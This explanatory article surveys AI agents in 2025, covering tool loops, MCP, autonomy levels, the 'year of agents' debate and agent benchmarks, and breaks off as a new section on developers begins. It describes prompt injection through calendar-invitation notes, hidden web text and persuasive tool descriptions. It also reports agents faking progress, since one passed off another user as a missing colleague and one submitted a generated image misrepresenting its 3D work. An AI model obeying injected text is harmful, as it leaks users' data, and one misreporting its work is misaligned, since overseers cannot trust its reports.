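# Why 2025 was called the year of AI agents, and how tool access changed the risks of deploying them

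## From chat assistants to agents that use tools

An AI agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web browser, a calendar, an email account or a terminal (the window in which programmers type commands). Most people first used language models through chat assistants like ChatGPT, which answer in text and leave a person to decide what to do with the answer. In 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and competitors including Anthropic and Google released several agents, and the label "year of agents" stuck, though some people disputed it. Agents also changed the risks, because a chat assistant's bad answer usually does damage only if a person acts on it, whereas an agent can act on its own mistake, for example by sending an email, before anyone checks it.

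The one-line definition above comes from *2025*, a review of that year in language models by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Others define "agent" differently. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) set practical tests instead of choosing among the definitions. To qualify, a system had to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own, choose between tools, and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them.

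### One tool call, step by step

A language model continues the text it is given, adding one short piece at a time that is likely to follow everything before it. Training makes these continuations useful as answers, but the model can't open a file or send a message on its own. When OpenAI introduced the first tools for ChatGPT in 2023, it said that all a language model can do "out-of-the-box is emit text", and that another process must carry out any instructions in that text.

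In an agent, that other process is the harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls, returns the results and enforces permissions. The model's context is everything it reads before its next step: instructions, user messages, documents and the results of earlier calls.

Dana, an office manager, wants to move a call with a supplier from Thursday to Friday. A chat assistant can draft a note to the supplier and explain how to edit a calendar entry. Dana then checks Friday's schedule, sends the note and moves the calendar entry. If the draft proposes a time when Dana is busy, Dana can catch the error before sending the note.

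An agent with access to Dana's calendar handles the same request in a loop:

1. The harness assembles the context: the developer's standing instructions, Dana's request, and a description of every available tool with the inputs it takes.
2. The model writes a tool call, a structured request in a format that the harness can read. Stripped down, it might look like `find_events(day="Thursday", guest="supplier")`. So far this is only text.
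3. The harness checks the request against its permissions, runs it on the calendar service and adds the result to the context: the time of the call, the guests, the notes in the invitation.
4. The model processes the longer context and writes another call, this time a search for free hours on Friday. The harness runs that too, and the result shows two o'clock open.
5. The model writes `move_event(id=481, to="Friday 14:00")`. This call changes something, so the harness may hold it and show Dana an approval prompt, a request that a person allow an agent's action before it runs.
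6. Once the calendar service confirms the change, the model writes an ordinary sentence with the new time. There is no further call to run, and the loop ends.

No programmer wrote that sequence in advance. If Friday had been full, the result in step 4 would have shown it, and the model could have tried Monday or asked Dana. The model only wrote requests, and the harness ran them on the calendar. So a rule in the harness, such as one that blocks calls to delete events, applies no matter what text the model produces.

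An agent can get better results by repeating the loop more times. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the launch post for an agent that searches the web and writes reports, has a chart of success on expert-level tasks against the maximum number of tool calls. OpenAI interpreted the chart to mean that the model does better the more it browses and thinks about what it finds.

Some agents have no calendar tool and work through the screen instead. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent that receives screenshots of a web browser and responds by clicking, scrolling and typing. The loop is the same, except that each result is a picture of the page. The agent can therefore use websites whose owners never built a connection for it.

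Step 3 is vulnerable because whoever sent the invitation also wrote its notes, and the harness places those notes in the same context as Dana's request. A sender could use the notes to tell the model to forward the week's appointments to an outside address. This is prompt injection, an attack that puts instructions into the text a model reads. It is called indirect when the instructions arrive in content such as a web page or an email. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives the example of a malicious instruction hidden in an invisible part of a web page, which could trick the agent into sharing a user's private data with the attacker.

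Developers can also run tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems a program can reach. When ChatGPT first ran code, OpenAI put the code in a sandbox with no internet access so that a faulty program could not affect anything outside it. A sandbox helps less with Dana's request, because the agent needs access to the real calendar to do the job.

### How a tool connects, and why its description matters

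Through most of 2024, linking a harness to a service such as a calendar generally meant building a custom connector for each pairing of an AI application with a service, so ten applications and twenty services could need 200 connectors. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered an open standard, MCP, to replace them. A company that wants to make its data or software available to AI applications runs an MCP server, and each application connects to it as an MCP client. The ten applications and twenty services then need one piece of software each, or 30 in total. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for popular systems, including Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. At the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed supported the protocol.

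When Dana's agent connects to a calendar server, the server sends a list of its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts. The harness copies this list into the model's context, since the model has no other way to find out what the tools do. The descriptions therefore document the tools and also influence what the model writes next.

The practice is older than MCP. In 2023, a ChatGPT plugin came with a small file containing two descriptions, one labelled for humans and one for the model. The two are nearly the same in OpenAI's sample file for a to-do list plugin. But they were separate fields, so a person could turn on a plugin after reading one description while the model used the other.

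The wording of a tool's description can by itself change which tool the model chooses. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, cyber security agencies from five countries warn that poor or deliberately misleading descriptions make agents select tools unreliably, and that agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. If Dana has two calendar tools installed, the model may call the one with the more persuasive description even if it is the worse tool. The agencies add that tools can send any kind of instruction back to the model, so both a tool's description and its results can carry a prompt injection.

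### Five levels of autonomy

An agent could check with Dana at every step of the rescheduling, or at none. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. To show that the level is a design choice, the paper describes how an agent with the same model, tools and computer would handle one request at each level. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

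| Level | User's role | How the research gets done | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and researches; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | Direct everything; the agent acts only on the user's call or approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan; the agent reads reports while the user analyses data | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
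| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and consults the user on which literature to pursue | Pause the agent, comment and request changes, often with no direct takeover |
| 4 | Approver | The agent shows its plan without waiting for comments, and stops for logins and for sign-off on the report's format | Choose beforehand which actions need approval, then approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report alone | Read the activity log or hit an emergency off-switch |

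A level 4 agent would ask Dana one question before moving the call. A level 5 agent would move it without asking, and Dana would see the change on the calendar.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, an agent's capacity to carry out intended actions. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. A program that can only run calculations, but does so all day without supervision, has high autonomy and low agency. Autonomy is low and agency high when an agent has a browser, a terminal and an inbox but keeps stopping for feedback. A developer can adjust the two independently, which gives two ways to limit the harm a mistake can do.

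An agent's level of autonomy is harder to measure than to define. Feng and colleagues suggest running the agent on a set of tasks alone, then letting a standby user help more and more until it reaches some threshold of success. The amount of help it needed determines its level. But this test measures a good deal of capability along with autonomy, so it fits poorly with their own definition, which depends on how the agent is designed. A clumsy agent designed to give the user no way to intervene is level 5 by that definition, yet it would fail the tasks when run alone and be rated lower.

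Staufer and colleagues applied the scale to real products using public information rather than experiments, so their ratings describe how companies present their agents. They rated ordinary chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business software was rated separately for setup and use. Employees configure an agent step by step at level 1 or 2, and it then often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an event such as an incoming email. A single product can also span several levels. Requests in ChatGPT's chat window range from plain questions (level 1) to largely independent action on websites (level 4), and Staufer and colleagues point out that users may not anticipate which requests will have real-world consequences.

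### From plugins to agents, 2023 to 2025

The main products arrived in this order:

- March 23, 2023: OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record the announcement of plugins, which let the model browse the web, run code and call outside services.
- Spring 2023: AutoGPT, an open-source program, runs OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop towards a goal that the user sets.
- July 6, 2023: OpenAI begins giving all subscribers to its Plus plan Code Interpreter, which lets ChatGPT write and run programs on files they upload.
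- October 2024: Anthropic demonstrates "computer use", in which its model Claude operates a computer through the screen. Willison, in *Introducing Operator* (2025), noted how closely OpenAI's later interface resembled it.
- November 25, 2024: Anthropic releases MCP.
- January 23, 2025: OpenAI launches Operator as a research preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan.
- February 2, 2025: OpenAI launches deep research, which takes 5 to 30 minutes over a report.
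- February 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Code, which writes code, runs it, inspects the results and tries again. Willison, who called it the year's most impactful event, recalls that it appeared as the second item in a post about a new model.
- May 2025: OpenAI launches the cloud version of Codex, a coding agent that works in the background and submits its changes when it has finished, also by Willison's account.
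- July 17, 2025: OpenAI merges Operator and deep research into ChatGPT agent, which has its own virtual computer with a browser and a terminal.
- October 21, 2025: OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) presents a web browser built around ChatGPT. The company has since retired it.

Early tools mostly retrieved information. OpenAI limited its 2023 browser plugin to fetching pages, so it could not submit forms, and cited safety as one reason. Third-party plugins could take only constrained actions at the user's explicit request. Operator could fill in forms and place orders, and OpenAI's main protection for such actions was to have it ask the user before any significant step. Willison writes that most coding agents also ask by default for confirmation of almost every action.

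The loop was available from 2023, as AutoGPT showed, but Willison remembers 2024 as a year when everyone discussed agents and hardly anyone could point to one that worked. He credits the change to "reasoning" models, which companies train on problems with checkable answers until the models learn to work through intermediate steps. Early demonstrations of these models used puzzles, but Willison thinks their real value was in using tools, because they can plan several steps, carry them out and revise the plan when a result is wrong.

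Dana's request is a fair measure of how quickly agents developed. In January 2025 OpenAI listed managing calendars among the things Operator found difficult. By July the company was advertising "rearranging meetings" as a use for ChatGPT agent, although the product's direct calendar connection was read-only. OpenAI said that to change an entry, the user still had to log in to the calendar's website through the agent's browser. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI added a plugin to every ChatGPT plan that updates events directly in Apple's iCloud calendar. A month earlier it had begun offering some subscribers "dots", agents that keep working between conversations on their own cloud computers. Users set limits on what dots may do on their own.

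## Was 2025 the year of agents? The competing answers

Executives at AI companies began promising a year of agents in January 2025, before Claude Code, the cloud version of Codex or ChatGPT agent existed. Afterwards, some people thought the name had fitted, others disagreed, and a third group accepted it only for coding and search. Much of the disagreement was about the word "agent", which can mean a digital employee or a model that uses tools. But people also disagreed about facts, such as whether skill at programming would carry over to other office work.

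### The forecasts of January 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post on January 6 that AI agents might "join the workforce" for the first time during 2025 and noticeably change how much companies produce. The first prediction is modest, since a few agents at a few companies would satisfy it, but the second would require much more. Reporters soon left out this uncertainty. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025), published the next day, opens with Altman predicting that agents "will" join the workforce.

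Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, was more specific. In an interview at Davos on January 21, he said 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you". He said there was "no question" OpenAI would manage two such tasks, filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations. Axios ran the interview under the headline *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025), which is broader than anything Weil is quoted as saying. OpenAI launched Operator two days after the interview.

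Others described agents as employees. In a keynote at the CES trade show on January 6, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, predicted that companies' IT departments would become the HR departments of AI agents. Marc Benioff, who runs the business software company Salesforce, told Axios at Davos that the chief executives present were "the last CEOs who will manage a workforce of only human beings". He also forecast a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport quoted that phrase a year later in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*

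Some people selling agents were more cautious. Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, said at a December 2024 event that autonomous agents were at least a year away, according to Axios' *AI+ SF Summit* (2024).

### The case for yes

The forecasters had technical reasons for optimism. Reasoning models, which OpenAI had first released in September 2024, could plan their use of tools, and MCP was about two months old when they made their forecasts.

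Products then arrived from every large lab. Google released two coding agents, Gemini CLI and Jules. In April it introduced Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, whereas MCP covers how agents use tools. Fast Company Middle East's *AI agents 2025 recap* lists browsers with built-in agents from OpenAI, Perplexity, Opera and Microsoft. Anthropic and Google later gave their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source software, so rivals could build on them without depending on one company. The recap concludes that the idea of an agent became concrete for developers and consumers in 2025.

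Some large companies could also point to agents at work. For *Fortune*, John Kell (2025), in *2025 was the year of agentic AI. How did we do?*, collected several cases:

- Capital One, a US bank, built an agent for car dealerships that answers shoppers' questions and books test drives. The bank's head of enterprise AI says it is 55% more successful at turning leads into buyers.
- PepsiCo uses agents to help test software. Its strategy chief says they found gaps that people working alone would have missed.
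- JLL, a property firm, offers an agent that can adjust a building's temperature after a tenant complains.
- Salesforce had closed 18,000 deals for Agentforce, its platform for building agents, since October 2024.

These cases are the closest agents came to "joining the workforce" in 2025. They are enough to support the modest half of Altman's forecast, but they support the other half much less. Every figure comes from the company concerned, and Kell does not say what Capital One's 55% is measured against. A signed deal also shows only that a customer bought Agentforce, not that an agent is doing useful work. When Salesforce put an agent on its own support site, customers asked questions it couldn't answer and some replies took too long. Salesforce has since made the agent faster, and it has handled more than two million interactions. Kell himself reports that many organisations were still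 stuck at the pilot stage.

### The case for no

In early January 2026, Newport judged 2025 against Altman's and Weil's predictions. He granted that agents had become very good at programming problems with many steps. But he said the industry had expected this skill to spread to other kinds of task, which didn't happen, and nobody had produced an equivalent of Claude Code for the rest of office work. As an example, he described ChatGPT agent spending fourteen minutes trying and failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. This is one anecdote, but drop-down menus are part of filling out forms, one of the two chores Weil had been sure agents would handle.

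Newport mistakenly places the success of Claude Code and Codex in "previous years", treating it as the starting point for 2025's expected advances. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI launched Codex's cloud version in May. Coding agents were therefore one of the year's results, and his verdict that "none of that ended up happening" is too strong, though his claim about other office work still holds.

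Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, had a more basic objection. He told Newport that the companies are "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools." Agents run on the same models as chatbots, and Marcus thinks those models will never deliver what the companies promised.

An unreliable model might make a bad agent because a long task gives it many chances to fail. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A chatbot with the same error rate would seem quite dependable, since a person reads each answer before acting on it.

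But agents can sometimes recover from a mistake, because the result of a tool call may reveal it. This works especially well in programming, where broken code usually produces an error message. Willison describes reasoning models tracing such errors through a large codebase to their cause. A booking form filled in with the wrong date, by contrast, may just return a confirmation. Programming also had an advantage in training, because a computer can check automatically whether code works, and the labs trained reasoning models on tasks that could be checked this way. These advantages partly explain why coding agents got good first and why Newport didn't see the skill spread, but they don't support Marcus's "never".

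Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, was a friendlier sceptic. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he spoke of a decade of agents and not a year. Karpathy said that he used Claude and Codex every day and found them "extremely impressive", but that the industry was over-predicting. He thought of an agent as "like an employee or an intern that you would hire", and said people don't give Claude or Codex an employee's work "because they just don't work". He said they weren't intelligent enough, were poor at using a computer through the screen, and lacked continual learning, so a user couldn't tell them something once and expect them to remember it.

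Part of his caution came from experience. In OpenAI's early years, Karpathy worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. He told Patel the project was far too early. An agent that starts out pressing keys at random almost never completes a task, so it almost never gets the reward it needs to learn from. The project lacked a language model to build on. Karpathy thinks researchers have tried to build the complete agent too soon several times, and that today's agents may still be missing pieces. His ten-year estimate rests more on intuition. He called the problems tractable but difficult and said that, averaging it out, "it just feels like a decade to me".

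### Gartner's cancellation forecast and "agent washing"

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted on June 25 that companies would cancel over 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Its analyst Anushree Verma called most such projects early experiments "mostly driven by hype" and said that current models could not achieve complex business goals on their own.

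In the same release, Gartner accused many vendors of "agent washing", which means selling an existing product as an agent without giving it substantial new abilities. The product might be a chatbot, an AI assistant or robotic process automation, which is software that repeats a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were "real". It published no list or test with the estimate, so outsiders can't check it. The test matters because buyers could reasonably disagree about whether a support chatbot that uses tools in a loop, looking up an order and then issuing a refund, is an agent or a relabelled chatbot.

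In the June release, Gartner forecast growth as well as cancellations. It expected 33% of enterprise software applications to include agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. Two months later, Gartner (2025) forecast a larger share sooner, with 40% of enterprise applications having "task-specific AI agents" by the end of 2026. The two growth forecasts are consistent only if a task-specific agent is easier to build than whatever "agentic AI" meant in June. Both are compatible with the cancellations, since companies could abandon many of their own projects while software suppliers add agents to products those companies already use.

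On October 1, 2026, Gartner (2026) repeated its cancellation forecast with the same share, deadline and three causes. The firm has also put agentic AI at the "Peak of Inflated Expectations", the point on its yearly chart of new technologies where enthusiasm most exceeds results. According to Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, most deployments are still narrow, and fully autonomous agents are not ready for most business uses.

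The forecast is weak evidence about 2025. It concerns the end of 2027, which is still a year away, and neither release reports how many projects companies have cancelled so far. Gartner also doesn't compare agent projects with ordinary software projects, which companies cancel too. If the forecast comes true at 40% or a little over, most agent projects will have survived. Gartner also has its own commercial interest, since the June release ends by directing clients to a report on how to avoid "Agentic AI Failure".

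### Yes, for coding and search

Willison started 2025 by predicting that agents were not going to happen. One reason was that models are gullible. They tend to treat the text they read as true, including text an attacker wrote, and he didn't think anyone could fix that. The other was that he took "agent" to mean a replacement for a human employee, which he considered "laughable science fiction".

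Willison had also been avoiding the word "agent". He once asked people on Twitter to define it and got 211 answers, which a Google model sorted into 13 groups. In September, Willison (2025) settled on the tools-in-a-loop definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. Anthropic was already using something close to it, and he judged that most engineers who said they were building an agent now meant this. The definition includes a goal so that the loop has a point at which to stop. He considered requiring that a user set the goal but decided against it, since one model can already set goals for another.

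In the same post he rejected the employee definition again, this time because AI agents can't be held accountable. A person can take responsibility for a mistake and learn from it, he wrote, but putting an AI agent on a performance improvement plan "makes no sense at all".

A month later, Willison accepted 2025 as the year of agents. He judged the two meanings of "agent" separately rather than changing the definition to fit. In his December review, he calls his prediction "half right" because the science-fiction assistant that does anything you ask never appeared. He was wrong about systems that do useful work through a series of tool calls, and using them changed his mind. From October, he ran Anthropic's web version of Claude Code almost daily, often starting several jobs at once from his phone.

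Search was the other success he named. He writes that connecting a language model to a search engine used to give questionable results, but by the end of the year ChatGPT could often answer even his more complex research questions. OpenAI's deep research and its imitators were popular in the first half of 2025, then lost popularity because GPT-5 and Google's AI search mode could produce comparable results in a fraction of the time. Search agents thus became part of ordinary chat, where most users would not think of them as agents.

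The strongest commercial evidence is for coding. Anthropic said Claude Code had $1 billion in run-rate revenue as of December 2, 2025, less than ten months after its release. Run-rate revenue projects a recent period's revenue over a full year, so the figure implies sales of roughly $83 million a month at that point, and Claude Code's actual revenue for 2025 would have been well below $1 billion. Programmers and their employers were willing to pay a great deal for an agent, but the revenue figure doesn't measure whether their companies produced more as a result, as Altman had forecast they would.

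Karpathy's later statements complicate this answer. In the autumn he had found coding agents "net unhelpful" for his project nanochat, which has an unusual structure. They were good at boilerplate, the routine code that is common online, but they kept misreading his code as if it followed the usual conventions. A few months later, in The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he described Claude and Codex crossing "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. In February, Willison (2026) quoted him again: "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

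If Karpathy is right, even the narrow "yes" depends largely on the last month of the year, although Willison had been getting useful work out of these agents well before that. They probably wanted different things from the agents. Willison often used them for small, self-contained projects, while Karpathy had wanted help with precisely arranged code of a kind that was rare in the models' training data. Karpathy's reversal also counts against Marcus, because the agents improved this much while still running on large language models.

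### How the label spread while the definition changed

The people who announced the year of agents were mostly selling something connected with it. OpenAI was about to release Operator, Salesforce already had Agentforce, and Nvidia makes the chips that run the models. They often made their forecasts at conferences, to reporters who needed a theme for the year. Qualcomm, another chipmaker, sponsored the Davos conversations in which Weil spoke. These commercial interests don't make the forecasts false, but the label was in use before there was much evidence for it, and companies could then apply it to later products. OpenAI released an Agents SDK, a set of code libraries for developers, in March and called its July product "ChatGPT agent". Researchers also took up the word. Staufer and colleagues counted more than twice as many papers mentioning AI agents in 2025 as in the previous five years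 combined.

People were predicting the arrival of agents decades before 2025. In a 1984 interview that Willison includes in his collection of definitions, Steve Jobs said the next stage of computing would be "agents", which he compared to a little person inside the box who anticipates what you want. He expected them to start maturing in the late 1980s or early 1990s.

Academics used the word in several ways. In *What is an agent?*, the software developer Gareth Andrew cites the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, a definition broad enough to include a thermostat. Other researchers used a narrower definition. A commenter on simonw, Willison's newsletter, recalled a group at Sun Microsystems in the late 1990s that used the belief-desire-intention model, in which an agent has a picture of the world (its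 beliefs), outcomes it is meant to bring about (its desires) and plans it has committed itself to (its intentions). By 1994 the disagreement was already a joke in the field. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge passed on a colleague's remark that "what is an agent?" embarrassed agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed everyone else in AI.

During 2025 the common meaning of "agent" moved towards Anthropic's, a language model that can use software tools and act with some autonomy, but not everywhere at once. At that year's AI Engineer Summit, the speaker swyx showed a slide with nine ways of describing agents. According to the account published by AI Engineer, he urged people to pay attention to OpenAI's latest definition because the company would build around it. That advice was hard to follow. Willison calls OpenAI the biggest single source of confusion, since Altman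 liked to define agents as systems that "can do work for you independently", ChatGPT agent was a tool for operating a browser, and the Agents SDK came closest to tools in a loop.

Even the newer definition can count ordinary chatbots as agents. Another comment on simonw points out that a chatbot asked to recommend restaurants will also run tools in a loop to find them. Under Willison's definition, some of the growth in "agents" is therefore chatbots gaining a search tool. Staufer and colleagues avoid this by requiring that an agent be able to change things on a computer, but that would exclude systems that only search and summarise, which make up much of Willison's second success.

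This is how the main definitions answer the question:

| What "agent" means | Who uses it | Was 2025 the year? |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that perceives its environment and acts on it | Russell and Norvig, cited by Andrew | No more than any other year |
| A language model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal | Willison; Anthropic's is close | Yes, for coding and search |
| A general-purpose system that works with limited supervision and can change things on a computer | Staufer and colleagues | Yes, if the test is products on the market |
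| A system that does work for you independently | Altman | Partly, and mostly in programming |
| Something like an employee or intern | Karpathy; Benioff's forecast also implies it | No |

A single survey can support either answer. Gartner (2025) questioned 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025, and 75% said their organisations were piloting, deploying or already using some form of AI agent. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones.

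The shift in meaning makes the January forecasts look more accurate. Altman, Huang and Benioff had talked about a workforce, but most of the people who said "yes" in December were talking about models that use tools, which is an easier standard to meet. In a post on Karpathy's interview, Willison (2025) noted that he and Karpathy barely disagreed: employee replacements that learn on the job were definitely not arriving in 2025, and coding agents that are very good at using tools were already here. The narrower meaning suits Weil's forecast best, because he promised agents that would do chores rather than work as colleagues. How reliably they did those chores is still an open question.

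In January 2026, OODA Loop's *CEOs at Davos are buying into the agentic AI hype* applied the label to the new year: "This will actually be the year of agentic AI." For work outside programming, 2026 does seem to fit the label better, even at OpenAI, which made the original forecast. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that Codex began producing most of the text its legal, finance and recruiting staff generated with AI around April 2026. Among its researchers, median use in June 2026 was 56 times the level of November 2025. OpenAI measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text a model writes, and an agent uses many more of them than a chatbot does, so the amount of work done will have grown by less than that.

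## How much work agents could do, in 2025 and since

Several research groups gave agents tasks that people had already done, which measures agents' work more directly than token counts do. In 2025 agents did well on self-contained programming problems and badly on most office and freelance work. One trial found that experienced programmers were slower with AI than without it. Scores have since risen so much that results from 2026 are little help in judging whether 2025 deserved to be called the year of AI agents.

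### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only a fraction of that time.

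METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the researchers arrive at the number:

1. They assemble tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically.
2. They pay professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks they have no reliable times and use estimates.
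3. They run each agent six times on every task and check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. They fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the paper's co-authors, uses the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. METR put the model's 50% horizon at about 4 hours and 50 minutes, but its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. Anyone who needed a task done correctly four times out of five could therefore trust Opus 4.5 only with tasks that take a person about half an hour.

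The 50% in a model's time horizon is an average across tasks of that length, so the model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

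By Willison's reading of METR's chart, the best models of 2024 could only complete tasks that take humans less than 30 minutes, so the horizon grew roughly tenfold in 2025. Kwa and colleagues had found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. At the seven-month pace, 30 minutes would have grown to only about an hour and forty minutes in a year.

A tenfold rise is also harder at this length than at shorter ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty increases steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty climbs steeply after that. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little real improvement, but a rise from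 30 minutes to 5 hours, roughly what happened in 2025, takes much more.

The 2026 figures are higher and much less exact. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that much too conservative. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because METR has few long tasks that the newest models fail. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that the tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

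The growth rate is more robust than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

But the tasks are much tidier than most jobs. Each has clear instructions and is scored automatically, and can be done without knowing about earlier conversations or how an unfamiliar company works. METR therefore compares the times people took on its tasks to those of a new hire or a freelancer, and warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do an experienced employee's day of work.

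Data from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their staff's use of AI. His figures imply that, at 80% success, internal horizons were only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The METR-style horizons for matching models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The comparison is rough, because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from a different index of model ability, and critics pointed out that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Still, OpenAI has itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original ones.

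### Office work, freelance projects and computer use

*TheAgentCompany*, by Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), tested agents inside a simulated software company with a chat system, shared files and a project tracker. The 175 tasks covered programming, project management, human resources, finance and administration. Language models played the colleagues an agent might need to ask for information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the first round, finished 24% of the tasks. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished about 30%.

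The agents did better at programming than at administration or finance, although many people would find the office tasks easier. In one odd failure, an agent couldn't find the right person in the chat system, so it gave another user that person's name and carried on as if it had found them.

A simulated company can only approximate paid work, so the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance projects. The index contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total. The Decoder says they came from 358 freelancers. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects span 23 fields and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or more than 25 hours each on average. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Another supplied a voiceover and asked for a one-minute animated ad for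 a tree-care company.

Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what the paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's version is at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%, or six projects out of 240.

In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, although The Decoder gives 16.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Changes to the testing also contributed to the rise. The testers had improved the harness by adding a second agent that criticised the first one's work and sent it back for revision, and they allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for other models.

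The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human evaluators accepted. GPT-5.5 had once submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, while the 3D model it was supposed to depict was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch. Automatic scoring can therefore overrate an agent most on the kinds of work where clients would be hardest to please.

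Time horizons don't fit this work either. A model's success rate on the index doesn't fall as projects get longer, because some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, are beyond current models, while some that take a person hours are easy for them. A five-hour horizon on METR's tasks is therefore very weak evidence that a model can do a five-hour graphic design job. Even a very high score on the index would leave part of a freelancer's job untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that such projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas many jobs include working out what needs doing.

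Agents improved much faster at operating a computer. OSWorld tests them on 369 tasks in web applications, desktop programs and files. According to Steel.dev's *OSWorld*, a program checks the result of each task rather than the agent's description of it. People complete about 72% of the tasks. The model behind Operator scored 38.1% in January 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.3% that November. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the benchmark's creators fixed some faulty tasks in July.

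By August 2026, Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the best system 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. OSWorld's creators had by then released OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on it, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

### Experienced developers, with and without AI

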